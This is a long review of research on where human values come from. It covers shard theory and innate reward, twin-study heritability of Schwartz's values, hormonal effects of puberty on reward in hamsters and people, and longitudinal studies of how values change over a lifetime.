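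The simplest form of shard theory has trouble explaining the salt experiment. Approaching the salt lever had never brought the rats anything good, so past reward can't have strengthened the thought of doing it. Byrnes's account doesn't have this problem. Pope and Turner could reply that the innate circuits do more than strengthen past thoughts when a bodily need is involved. Researchers would find it much harder to test whether these circuits also keep judging thoughts about promises, because they can't suddenly give someone a new need for approval as they gave the rats a need for salt.

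## How much of the difference between people's values is inherited

Researchers can use twins to estimate how much genetic differences affect people's values. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins have more similar values than fraternal twins, the likely reason is that their genes are more similar.

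### How the twin method works

Researchers measure how closely twins' scores match by calculating a correlation. It is 0 if one twin's score gives no clue to the other's, and 1 if it predicts the other's exactly. Suppose that identical twins correlate 0.45 on how much they value tradition, and fraternal twins 0.25. In the simplest model, only genes and a shared upbringing make twins alike. Fraternal twins share the upbringing but only half of the genetic part:

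identical twins: genes + shared upbringing = 0.45

fraternal twins: ½ × genes + shared upbringing = 0.25

The difference between the two lines, 0.20, is half of the genetic part, so heritability is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. Genetic differences therefore account for 40% of the differences between people's scores. Shared upbringing accounts for 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05. The remaining 0.55 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, such as separate friends or an illness that only one of them had, and from measurement error, such as a child misreading a question.

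The most disputed assumption is that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect their values. Felson (2014) notes that identical twins do have more similar environments, but that there is little evidence that this makes them more alike. Behaviour geneticists have therefore generally trusted the method. But if similar treatment raised the identical twins' correlation by only 0.05, the formula would overstate heritability by 0.10.

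The formula also assumes that people don't choose partners with values like their own. If they do, and genes partly explain the match, fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genetic differences. Their values will then be more strongly correlated, and the formula will wrongly attribute some of the effect of genes to upbringing.

Another difficulty is that parents can pass on values by example as well as through genes. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that both can produce the same pattern of family resemblance, so researchers may need data from separated families, such as adoptive ones, to tell them apart. A few studies have used twins raised apart. In 1990, Niels Waller and colleagues studied both twins raised apart and twins raised together, and estimated the heritability of religious values at 52%. In 1992, Keller and colleagues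 studied what twins raised apart valued in their work, and their heritability estimates ranged from 18% for altruism to 56% for achievement.

### Twin studies of Schwartz's values

Knafo and Spinath (2011) carried out the first twin study of children's values, *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*. They gave Schwartz's portraits to 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Heritability was 0.34 for the contrast between conservation and openness to change, and 0.49 for the contrast between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. Individual experience and measurement error accounted for the rest of the variation.

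Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of German twins in the same age range, possibly including some of the same children. They also surveyed the parents, so they could account for how similar the parents were to each other and estimate how much parents influence their children's values by means other than genes. They measured only eight of the ten values to avoid tiring the children.

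| Value | Identical twins' correlation | Same-sex fraternal twins' correlation | Estimated heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Benevolence | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Self-direction | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Conformity | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Stimulation | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Power | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Hedonism | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Security | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0 |

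The estimates differ from what the simple formula would give because Kandler and colleagues fitted a model to all the relatives at once, including parents and twins of opposite sexes. For benevolence, the formula gives 2 × (0.45 − 0.12) = 0.66, which is more than the identical twins' correlation of 0.45, so the effect of upbringing would have to be negative. Kandler and colleagues explain this by genes that work in combination. Identical twins share every combination but fraternal twins share few, so fraternal twins can be less than half as similar as identical twins.

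The average heritability was 0.26, or 0.37 after a correction for measurement error. Even with that correction, experiences the twins didn't share accounted for about half of the differences between children.

Parents seemed to have little influence. The correlation between a parent's values and a child's was mostly between 0.05 and 0.20, and genes could explain most of that. What parents passed on other than through genes accounted for only about 1% of the differences between children's values, on average. Another 7% came from parts of the twins' shared environment that didn't depend on their parents' values, perhaps including mutual friends.

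These results seem to contradict theories in which children learn values through their parents' praise, example and instruction, but they count more heavily against the idea that children differ in their values mainly because their parents do. Two sisters can react differently to the same strict father, and in a twin study that difference counts as individual experience. Parents in one society may also mostly teach the same things. Kandler and colleagues found that both children and parents gave benevolence one of the highest ratings and power the lowest. If nearly all parents teach their children that helping people matters more than bossing them about, this could strongly affect what the average child values without making children differ from each other.

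Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, tested 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. The children sorted cartoon stickers of a character doing things such as helping others, according to how important each action was to them. Heritability was 47% for self-enhancement, 31% for conservation, 29% for self-transcendence and zero for openness to change. Shared environment accounted for 19% of the differences in openness to change.

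The German studies did find genetic influence on openness to change. The children's ages, the country or the different tests might explain why the results differ, but so might chance. Only 62 of the Israeli pairs were identical. With the correlations in the tradition example, the simple formula would have a margin of error of about ±0.5 for a sample of that size, and about ±0.35 even for the larger German sample. Fitting a model can narrow these margins, but the difference between 0.27 for conformity and 0.39 for self-direction is still too small to mean much.

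The overall pattern is more reliable. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values in most studies. Shared family environment generally had a weaker effect, while individual experience affected every value. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but this range overstates heritability because it leaves out estimates too small to be significant.

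### How the estimates change with age

Genes seem to explain more of the differences between people's values as they grow up, at least for religion. In a 2011 twin study by Button and colleagues, the heritability of religious values rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood, while the effect of shared environment fell from 44% to 37%. Uzefovsky and colleagues, who describe the study, knew of no other that had followed twins' values over time.

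In 2005, Laura Koenig and colleagues found a larger change when they asked 273 pairs of male twins, aged 33 on average, how religious they were and how religious they had been growing up. Genes accounted for 12% of the differences in religiousness in adolescence and 44% in adulthood. The share explained by shared environment fell from 56% to 18%. The figures for adolescence rely on the men's memories, and brothers who recalled the same family routine may have overestimated how alike they had been. But the direction of the change makes sense, because parents often decide whether a teenager goes to church, while a man of 33 can decide for himself.

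Neither study measured Schwartz's ten values. The absence of genetic influence on openness to change at age seven might fit the same pattern, but researchers would have to test the same twins again when they are older to find out.

### What heritability doesn't show

Heritability concerns differences between people, so it can be close to zero for a drive that everyone is born with. Nearly everyone who goes a day without water gets thirsty. Genes help build the circuits that produce thirst, but if those circuits work much the same in everyone, genetic differences can't explain why one person is thirstier than another. For the same reason, the heritability estimate of zero for security doesn't show that children have to learn to want safety.

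Heritability also depends on how much people's circumstances differ. Suppose that in one country the variance in people's scores, a measure of how widely they are spread, is 10, with 4 coming from genetic differences and 6 from differences in experience. Heritability is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. If schools and neighbourhoods become more alike, so that experience contributes only 2, heritability rises to 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67, although nobody's genes have changed. So an estimate from Germany may not apply to another country and can't explain why two countries have different values. A heritability of 0.40 also doesn't mean that 40% of any one person's attachment to tradition comes from their genes.

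Genes can also affect values through experience. A girl born with a strong taste for excitement may take up climbing, make friends with other climbers and learn from them to value adventure. Her identical twin is likely to do something similar, so a twin study would count this learning as genetic influence. Children also provoke different reactions from adults. Parents might give a cautious son fewer chances to explore, so he might come to care even more about safety.

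A heritable value can still change. In *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, Dolan (2024) reports that both genes and environment help keep people's political views stable, but that changes in those views come largely from the environment.

### Miller's argument against shard theory

In 2022, Geoffrey Miller argued that behaviour genetics contradicts shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's view that people learn their values from simple innate rewards. He called it a relatively "Blank Slate" theory, in which everyone inherits much the same few rewards and people differ because of their upbringing and culture.

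Miller cited evidence that political views are about 40% heritable, and that genes also influence religious belief, moral attitudes and tastes in food. He noted that the heritability of several traits rises with age, and that for intelligence it goes from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood. He argued that genetic influence should fade with age if genes only set up some basic rewards before birth and experience did the rest. He also cited brain scans showing genetic influence on the structure of the cortex, which shard theory treats as mostly learning from scratch.

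Pope was surprised by the criticism, because he already guessed that genes explain about half of the differences in people's values. He said that shard theory is about how genes influence values and doesn't predict a particular level of heritability. It also doesn't require everyone to have the same innate rewards. He thinks, for example, that people could breed domesticated foxes only because the animals' reward circuits already differed.

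Suppose two children learn all their values from reward, but one was born with a brain that responds twice as strongly to smiles. That child will probably care more about pleasing people. Identical twins would usually respond to smiles equally strongly, so they would learn more similar values than fraternal twins. We should therefore expect values to be heritable if people learn them but differ genetically in what they find rewarding.

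Steven Byrnes, who finds twin studies convincing, used this idea to explain why heritability rises with age. He imagined a girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian politics appeal to her, but who never hears an argument for such politics as a child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to come across ideas that suit her. Pope added that innate rewards keep influencing people throughout their lives.

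Byrnes and Pope also accept that genes affect the cortex. Byrnes thinks that genes lay down its large-scale wiring, which biases each area towards learning certain kinds of pattern, but that people still have to learn the patterns. Turner similarly thinks that mathematical skill is probably heritable, but doubts that evolution built it in. Genes might instead affect how well the relevant parts of the brain learn.

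Miller replied that this focus on brain wiring neglects what evolution shaped behaviour to do. Animals of many species reliably avoid predators and look after their young, so he doubted that the way brains develop limits evolution very much. Turner agreed that evolution has shaped people to do such things, but still doubted that genes could build a circuit that responds only to thoughts of death. He pointed out that we notice the dangers animals evolved to avoid and could easily overlook those they never evolved a way to avoid. By then, Miller thought they agreed on most points.

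Twin studies rule out the idea that everyone is born with the same drives and the same way of learning, and that only experience makes people's values differ. If that were true, identical twins would be no more alike in their values than fraternal twins unless people treated them more alike. Pope and Turner don't hold this view, so Miller's evidence doesn't refute their shard theory. It doesn't support it either, since the theory is compatible with almost any moderate heritability.

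Researchers also can't use twin studies to work out how many innate drives there are or where in the brain genetic differences have their effect. A gene might make a boy value sport by changing his reward circuits, by helping him learn movements quickly, or by making him tall enough to be good at basketball. The correlations between twins could be the same in each case. Researchers could learn more by identifying the genetic variants involved and finding out which cells they affect, but Miller agreed in 2022 that there were not yet very good studies of this kind on political, religious and moral values. Byrnes's explanation is also incomplete, because he doesn't know what sort of innate reward would make someone like Alice sympathetic to authoritarian ideas.

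## What puberty changes and how

Twin studies can show that genes affect what people care about, but not when an innate drive begins to work. Hunger works from birth, while sexual attraction comes later. A boy who finds kissing disgusting at seven may be eager to kiss someone at fourteen. He may have learned this from films and older friends, or the brain circuits that determine what he finds rewarding may have changed as he grew. These explanations are hard to separate in people because teenagers' bodies, brains and social lives all change at the same time. They are easier to separate in animals, and some of the clearest evidence comes from male hamsters.

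### The hormones of puberty

Puberty starts in the hypothalamus. Neurons that make a small protein called kisspeptin become more active and stimulate other cells, which release gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH) in pulses. GnRH travels through small blood vessels to the pituitary gland, just below the brain, and the pituitary releases two more hormones into the bloodstream. These make the testes produce testosterone and the ovaries produce oestrogens. In 2003, two research teams reported that people whose kisspeptin receptors don't work do not go through puberty. The timing of puberty is less well understood. *Raging Hormones* (White, Estrada Gonzalez and Moriarty, 2022) lists body fat, the body's stress-hormone system and genes as likely influences.

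The adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, follow a separate schedule from the ovaries and testes and start earlier. Usually between the ages of 6 and 9, they begin to release more androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone. The adrenal androgens cause pubic hair, acne and body odour. The ovaries typically increase their hormone output between 9 and 14, and the testes between 10 and 15.

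Sex hormones reach the brain through the blood. They enter cells and attach to receptors that switch genes on or off. Some brain cells convert testosterone into an oestrogen, so testosterone can act through two kinds of receptor. According to *The elusive concept of sexual motivation* (Ventura-Aquino and Ågmo, 2023), animals show sexual motivation only when they have enough of these hormones. In male rats, this motivation depends on androgen receptors in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, and in female rats on oestrogen receptors further back in the hypothalamus.

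The hormones affect other regions too. Part of the amygdala combines what a rodent smells with information about its hormones, and can pass the result to the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. *A Positive Affective Neuroendocrinology Approach to Reward and Behavioral Dysregulation* (Welker, Gruber and Mehta, 2015) cites research on California mice that links testosterone's effect on aggression to androgen receptors in the ventral striatum. Researchers know much less about how these hormones work in people. Ventura-Aquino and Ågmo say it isn't even clear whether human sexual motivation arises in the brain or elsewhere in the body.

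### Lasting and temporary effects

Hormones can change behaviour in two ways. *Organizational effects* are changes to brain structure that remain after the hormone has gone. *Activational effects* need the hormone to be present. In 1959, Charles Phoenix and colleagues gave testosterone to pregnant guinea pigs. When the daughters grew up, they were less likely than other females to adopt the female mating posture, even after the researchers gave them female hormones. Testosterone before birth seemed to have changed their brains permanently.

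Researchers used to look for organizational effects only around birth, but it now seems that these effects also occur during puberty. To test this, they castrate some males before puberty and others in adulthood, then give both groups testosterone as adults. If the groups still behave differently, the likely reason is that only one had testosterone during puberty. *Pubertal Testosterone Programs Adult Behavioral Adaptations to Sexual Experience* used this method with 109 male hamsters, including control groups, and concluded that testosterone at puberty has a lasting influence on how males adapt their behaviour as they gain sexual experience.

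The same hormone can have opposite effects at different ages. *Peri-pubertal exposure to testicular hormones organizes response to novel environments* explains that adult male rodents given testosterone spend more time in the unpleasant parts of an unfamiliar place. Exposure early in life seems to make them spend less time there as adults.

### A smell that becomes rewarding

Male Syrian hamsters rely on smell to recognise a mate. A female marks the area around her burrow with vaginal secretions, and the smell attracts males so strongly that a male will mount another male if researchers have put the secretions on him. Young males aren't attracted to the smell. Their puberty lasts from about four to seven weeks of age, and *Testosterone differentially modulates the display of agonistic behavior and dominance over opponents* reports that their testosterone rises from undetectable to adult levels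 within three weeks.

In *Neural and Endocrine Mechanisms Underlying Adolescent Maturation of Social Reward*, Bell (2012) first tested whether the secretions are rewarding to adult males that have never mated. She used *conditioned place preference*, a test in which an animal comes to prefer the place where it met something rewarding. Twenty males explored a box with two very different compartments, and Bell noted which one each male liked less. Over the next ten days, each male spent half an hour a day in the box, alternating between compartments. Ten males smelled the secretions whenever they were in the compartment they had liked less, while the other ten never smelled them.

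When the males could choose again, with no secretions in the box, those that had smelled the secretions spent more of their time than before in the compartment where they had smelled them. The control group showed no reliable change. Males that mated in the compartment also came to prefer it, after only three sessions with a female. In a pilot study, three sessions with the secretions alone hadn't been enough to create a preference.

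*Adolescent gain in positive valence of a socially relevant stimulus* (Bell, De Lorme and colleagues, 2012) then compared 22 adults with 18 juveniles that were 20 days old at the start. As before, the 11 adults that smelled the secretions came to prefer the compartment, but the 9 juveniles that smelled them did not. The juveniles could learn this kind of preference, because 11 others came to prefer a compartment where they had found sweet cereal, and 8 more preferred one where they had received cocaine.

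The result is not clear-cut. Bell compared each group's behaviour only with its own behaviour before training, not adults directly with juveniles. The juveniles' scores moved slightly towards the compartment with the secretions, though chance could explain the shift. With nine animals, the experiment could easily have missed a weak preference, and Bell allows that the secretions may be a weak reward for juveniles. Even for adults, the evidence that the secretions are rewarding depends on the test, since male hamsters in an earlier experiment did not press a bar to get them.

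### Why it matters that the males had never mated

The adult male hamsters had not mated, so the smell of a female could not have gained value from sexual reward, the way the tone in the reward-learning example gained value from the juice that followed it. If they had mated, the difference between the ages could have meant only that adults had learned more. Bell concludes that the smell itself is rewarding to an adult, as sweetness is.

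The males had some experience of females, since they grew up with their mothers. But contact with a mother is probably not enough to make the smell attractive, because the juveniles had left theirs only two days before the experiment began and the smell did not attract them.

The hamsters still had to learn where the smell would be. Development determined whether the smell was rewarding, and learning then made them attracted to a compartment they had at first liked less.

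### Testosterone and dopamine

Adults differ from juveniles in many ways besides their hormones, so Bell and Cheryl Sisk changed testosterone levels directly in *Dopamine Mediates Testosterone-Induced Social Reward in Male Syrian Hamsters* (2013). Juveniles given testosterone formed the preference, while castrated adults formed it only if they received replacement testosterone. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors removed the preference in the testosterone-treated juveniles.

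The drug might have hidden a preference by making the juveniles feel ill or move less. Bell and Sisk tested for both, and checked whether the drug made it harder for the animals to find food. They concluded that the drug had made the secretions less rewarding. The experiment doesn't show where in the brain dopamine has this effect. Dopamine may act in the ventral striatum, but rodents also release it in the preoptic area when they smell a possible mate.

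De Lorme, Bell and Sisk (2012), in *Maturation of social reward in adult male Syrian hamsters*, tested whether males need testosterone during puberty to find the secretions rewarding as adults. They castrated some males before puberty and others as adults, and later gave both groups testosterone. Both groups came to prefer the compartment with the secretions. The effect of testosterone is therefore activational, meaning that a male that missed normal puberty can still find the smell rewarding once he has the hormone.

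Castrated males that received replacement testosterone still formed the preference, which also helps to rule out another explanation. Adult males release a burst of testosterone when they smell the secretions, and testosterone can be rewarding to rodents, so males might have learned the preference because the burst was rewarding. Castrated males have no testes to produce that burst.

### The part that hormones alone don't change

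Bell also measured the brain's response to the smell using Fos, a protein that many neurons make after they have been active. She gave cotton swabs to 16 juveniles and 16 adults, and half of each group got swabs carrying the secretions. The smell activated part of the amygdala at both ages, so the juveniles could detect it. It also activated some dopamine neurons at both ages. In adults only, it activated the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the prefrontal cortex, and certain midbrain cells that don't make dopamine.

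Bell suggested that the smell becomes rewarding when these extra parts of the reward circuit start to respond to it. If so, and if testosterone makes the smell rewarding, it should also produce the adult response in the circuit. She tested this by castrating about 60 juveniles and adults and giving half of them testosterone. A week later, the secretions activated the circuit in adults but not in juveniles, and testosterone made no difference at either age. *Adolescent brain maturation is necessary for adult-typical mesocorticolimbic responses*, the published version of this experiment, concludes that the brain has to mature before this circuit responds as it does in adults.

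This doesn't match the results for preference, which came from separate experiments:

| Males | Do they come to prefer the place with the smell? | Does the reward circuit respond as in adults? |
|---|---|---|
| Juveniles | No | No |
| Juveniles with added testosterone | Yes | No |
| Castrated adults | No | Yes |
| Castrated adults with replacement testosterone | Yes | Yes |

Juveniles with testosterone found the smell rewarding even though they lacked the adult Fos response, while castrated adults had the response but didn't find the smell rewarding. So this response can't be what makes the smell rewarding, at least not by itself. But Fos is a crude measure and may have missed the relevant brain activity. The animals also smelled the secretions only once before Bell examined their brains, whereas the preference took five sessions to form.

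The later changes in the brain may matter more for mating than for attraction. Testosterone makes juveniles interested in the secretions, but earlier research found that it doesn't make them mate as adults do. If so, a male's interest in females depends mainly on his current hormones, while mating successfully also depends on how far his brain has developed.

### Female mice and the smell of males

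Female mice also change their preference around puberty. Oboti, Trova and colleagues (2017), in *Activity Dependent Modulation of Granule Cell Survival in the Accessory Olfactory Bulb*, let young females investigate urine from adult males and adult females for ten minutes. At 20 days old, they spent more time on the females' urine, but at 41 days, when most females have had their first fertile cycle, they spent more time on the males'.

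Reward is only one possible reason for the females' change in preference. Mice detect some compounds in urine with an organ in the nose, and more of these compounds may reach it as the animal matures, although the same study found only weak evidence for this. The females lived in mixed housing, so they may have learned something about males. An animal can also investigate a smell without finding it pleasant. Oboti and colleagues removed the ovaries of some females to study new brain cells, but they didn't test whether this prevented the change in preference.

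Other research does link such preferences to hormones. *Neural and Hormonal Basis of Opposite-Sex Preference by Chemosensory Signals* describes an experiment in which castrated male rats temporarily showed the preference typical of females.

Oboti and colleagues also found that mature females learn to prefer particular males. For five days, females could touch the urine of one male but only smell the urine of another. Afterwards, mature females preferred the scent of the male whose urine they had touched, even from a distance. Females that had the same experience before puberty formed no such preference, and neither age group learned to prefer individual females in this way. Puberty may therefore give a female a new reward, through which she learns to seek out one male's scent. A similar process in people could help explain how a general change at puberty leads to an attachment to one classmate.

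### When attraction begins in people

In 2000, Gilbert Herdt and Martha McClintock argued that people first feel sexual attraction at about age ten. They relied on studies in which gay and straight people recalled when they had first been attracted to someone. Ten seemed too early for the testes and ovaries to be responsible, so Herdt and McClintock proposed that the adrenal glands were. They doubted that social experience could explain the timing, since American children don't go through any obvious social change at that age.

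But the onset of attraction around ten is a poor test of the idea. Going by the ages White and colleagues give for puberty, many girls' ovaries and some boys' testes are already producing more hormones by then. Adrenal hormones start to rise years earlier and keep rising into the early twenties, so Herdt and McClintock would still have to explain why attraction begins around ten. Memories of first attraction are also uncertain evidence. A woman who now knows she is attracted to women may remember an intense friendship at nine as her first crush, while someone else may forget a similar friendship.

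Some people are born unable to make or release enough GnRH. Their adrenal glands usually mature on time, but without treatment their testes or ovaries don't. If adrenal hormones are enough for attraction, these people should have their first crushes at about the same age as everyone else. Doctors generally find that untreated men have little sexual desire and that testosterone increases it, which suggests that hormones from the testes strengthen desire. These findings don't show when attraction begins, because a man with little desire at 20 could still have had a crush at 10.

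Comparisons of the same person before and after treatment can also be hard to interpret. Testosterone gives a young man a deeper voice and a more adult body, so other people may start to treat him as a possible partner. He may also expect the treatment to increase his desire. Because he lacked GnRH before birth, his brain may have missed early organizational effects that later treatment can't replace.

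In 1998, Jordan Finkelstein and colleagues reported a trial in which teenagers with delayed puberty received hormones during some periods and a placebo during others, to control for expectations. Testosterone increased boys' nocturnal emissions and how much they touched other people sexually. At the highest dose, oestrogen increased kissing and cuddling in girls. Most of the other sexual responses and behaviours the researchers asked about didn't change reliably. Hormones therefore seem to have some effect on teenagers' sexuality within months, but this trial gives little support to the idea that they quickly produce all of adult sexual interest.

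### Reward in the teenage brain

Brain scans might show whether puberty makes people more sensitive to rewards in general. In 2015, Barbara Braams and colleagues reported scanning 299 people aged 8 to 25 as they won or lost small amounts of money, and 254 people two years later. The nucleus accumbens responded to winning most strongly in the teenage years. People whose testosterone rose more between the scans tended to show a larger increase in this response.

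Other studies have found weaker responses to reward. In 2010, Erika Forbes and colleagues compared children aged 11 to 13 and found that the striatum responded less to winning in those further into puberty. Bell cites another study in which reward regions were less active in teenagers than in adults while they waited for an expected reward. White and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the small number of studies, which used different tasks and measured puberty in different ways.

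Waiting for a reward differs from receiving one, so some of these findings may be compatible. But money is a learned reward, and a 15-year-old can do more with it than an 8-year-old, so a stronger response to winning it could reflect what teenagers have learned about money rather than a change in an innate drive. The hamster experiments avoid this problem because the animals had never learned what the smell could lead to.

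### Separating age, hormones and experience

Simple comparisons between testosterone and behavior can be misleading. White and colleagues point out that, across age groups, American arrest rates correlate at 0.86 with normal testosterone levels in males and at 0.93 with normal levels in females, even though testosterone rises much less in females at puberty. Anything that increases through the teenage years, such as height or time spent away from parents, could correlate with arrests in the same way, so the correlation in males is not strong evidence that testosterone leads to crime.

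The best way to separate the effects of hormones from those of age is to change the hormones in animals of the same age. *Effects of suppressing gonadal hormones on response to novel objects* did this by blocking GnRH in rats from the age of 28 days. At 40 days, treated males were less interested in new objects than untreated males, while females showed no significant effect. Age can't explain the difference between the males, which suggests that testicular hormones can affect curiosity, a motive with no obvious connection to mating.

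Researchers can't ethically block healthy children's hormones, but they can compare children of the same age. One 14-year-old may not have started puberty while another already looks adult. If the second takes more risks, the difference isn't due to age, but it may come from experience rather than hormones. For example, older teenagers may invite a boy who looks 18 to parties and offer him drinks. To separate hormones from experience, researchers would have to measure both repeatedly and see which changes first. Even that may not separate them, because winning a competition or meeting someone attractive can raise a boy's testosterone.

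Giving people hormones in experiments avoids some of these problems. Welker and colleagues cite evidence that a dose of testosterone increases the ventral striatum's response to cues for money. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but a short-term effect on the response to money doesn't show that testosterone lastingly changes what someone cares about.

### What a new reward can explain

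The hamster experiments support the narrow conclusion that what an animal finds rewarding can change as it develops, without teaching or any experience of the benefits. People may well change in a similar way at puberty, but the causes are much harder to separate in the human evidence.

In his reply to Miller about heritability, Byrnes says he strongly believes that the innate reward function differs between stages of life because of development rather than learning, and gives the increase in sex drive at puberty as an example. The hamsters fit this view well, but their reward function could also stay the same throughout life and have testosterone as one of its inputs, just as the reward for eating depends on hunger.

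If he is right, even a small change in innate rewards could affect much of what a teenager wants. A girl who had no interest in her brother's friends may start to care about her clothes and learn the guitar because one of them plays. Her hormones would only have to make his attention more rewarding, and she could learn to value clothes and guitar playing as ways to get it.

None of this shows that puberty makes people more or less honest or loyal. Experiments on hamsters can't show that, and the human studies measured sexual behaviour, risk-taking or responses to money. Questionnaire studies do show that teenagers' values change, but hormones need not be the cause just because the change happens at the same age as puberty.

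Status is a more plausible link between hormones and personal values. White and colleagues report that testosterone has only a small association with antisocial behaviour, and only in males, and they discuss the idea that it mainly affects the drive for social dominance. If testosterone made status more rewarding, a teenager might come to care more about power or achievement. But groups differ in what earns status. A boy could win respect in one group by keeping a friend's secret and in another by lying to a teacher, so the same rise in testosterone might make one boy more loyal and another less honest.

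## How far values last or change over a lifetime

Psychologists have surveyed the same teenagers and adults repeatedly to find out whether what mattered to them at one age still matters later. The answer depends partly on what we mean by staying the same.

### Two meanings of stability

Suppose three friends rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 6 when they are 20, and again when they are 50.

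| | At 20 | At 50, if everyone moves up | At 50, if Asha and Carla swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Correlation with ratings at 20 | | 1 | −1 |

If everyone moves up, Carla still cares most about tradition and Asha least, so their *rank-order stability* is perfect even though all three have changed. If Asha and Carla swap, the average stays at 3, and a researcher who looked only at averages would miss the change.

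Neither measure shows whether Asha cares more about tradition than about pleasure. To find that out, researchers compare one person's ranking of all the values at two different times.

### From age ten to old age

The average importance children give to particular values changes quite a lot in early adolescence. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) surveyed 382 pupils six times over two years, starting when they were ten. Self-direction and hedonism rose the most, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the pupils differed from each other).

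Hedonism then seems to decline. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2025) followed 465 high-school students from age 15 to 18, using the newer 19-value questionnaire. Hedonism, stimulation and benevolence became less important relative to the other values, while power over other people and care for nature became more important. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years. Conservation, self-transcendence and power rose, and achievement fell.

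Few studies have followed older adults for long. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, studied 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 over three years and found their priorities highly stable. The exception was conservation among women, which was most stable at about 50 and less so afterwards. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times over 12 years. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, also give figures from an earlier study of Australian adults. The rank-order correlations vary widely:

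| Study | People | Interval | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | Pupils from age 10 | 2 years | 0.39 to 0.77, corrected for measurement error |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Students aged 15 to 18 | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Adults aged 20 to 28 | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77, on average |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | Australian adults | 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58 |
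| Leijen and colleagues | Dutch people aged 16 to 84 | 12 years | 0.44 on average |

The studies used different questionnaires, and correcting for measurement error raises a correlation, so the results don't show that ten-year-olds have firmer values than Australian adults. Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence that values settle with age. *Value development during adolescence* reports that rank-order stability increased among 520 Israeli adolescents over four yearly surveys.

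People's values probably changed less than the Dutch correlation of 0.44 suggests. The average correlation between consecutive surveys, usually one to three years apart, was only 0.53. If it fell short of 1 because of real, random changes that accumulated over time, the correlation after six such intervals would be about 0.53⁶, or 0.02. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from passing moods, misread questions and other noise that lowers the correlation between any two surveys equally, however far apart they are. Without that noise, the 12-year correlation could be as high as 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.83.

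People differ greatly in how much their values change. In the Dutch sample, the average correlation between a person's ordering of the values in 2008 and in 2020 was 0.61, but one person's order was identical and another's had almost reversed. Some of the similarity between a person's two orderings comes from priorities that nearly everyone shares, such as ranking benevolence near the top. Among the students aged 15 to 18, the average correlation was 0.66, but it fell to 0.45 when the researchers looked only at what was distinctive about each student's priorities.

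*The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009) combined four longitudinal studies and found that when one value became more important to someone, neighbouring values in Schwartz's circle tended to rise slightly and opposite values tended to fall. People's values changed more if they had been through more life-changing events, and age made little difference once the researchers took these events into account.

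### Growing older or belonging to a generation

Surveys that compare people of different ages at one time can't show whether anyone has changed. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a survey of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75. Older people gave more weight to conservation, as in earlier surveys. However, they valued respect more than younger people did and behaving properly less, even though both count as conformity. Such differences might arise only because people who are 70 now grew up in a different world from people who are 20.

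On average, Millennials in the Dutch study didn't come to value hedonism less over the 12 years, although they valued it more than any older generation did, as you'd expect if people grew out of wanting fun. They came to value security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence more, and power and stimulation less. The averages changed less in older generations, and hardly at all in the oldest.

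Smallenbroek and colleagues found a similar slowing in two German samples. One covered 1,209 highly educated supporters of the peace movement over 18 years, and the other covered 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. All broad groups of values changed until about age 40, with conservation and self-transcendence rising and self-enhancement falling.

The larger sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because its questionnaire was not designed to measure Schwartz's values. People's conservation scores came from how much they cared about a happy partnership and having children. A woman who starts a family at 30 could score higher on both without caring any more about tradition or obedience. The smaller sample, made up of peace activists, answered questions about social order, politeness and respect for tradition. Their conservation scores rose too, but peace activists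 may not be typical.

### New careers and new countries

People often choose jobs that already suit their values, so a difference in values between police officers and other people doesn't show that police work changed the officers. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues tested this in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* by surveying people at the start of a new career, degree or life abroad, and again later.

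English police recruits in their second week of training, who had not yet worked with experienced officers, already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than other Britons their age. Nine months later, after they had made arrests, their values had not moved further in that direction. Only 39 recruits answered both times, so the study could have missed a small change.

New psychology students valued benevolence and universalism more than new business students did, and power less. People who planned to study these subjects but wouldn't start for at least eight months already showed the same differences. Over the next two years, neither group moved reliably towards the values of its future profession. But psychology students who were considering management by their third year had come to value power more. Their new ambition might have caused this change or come after it.

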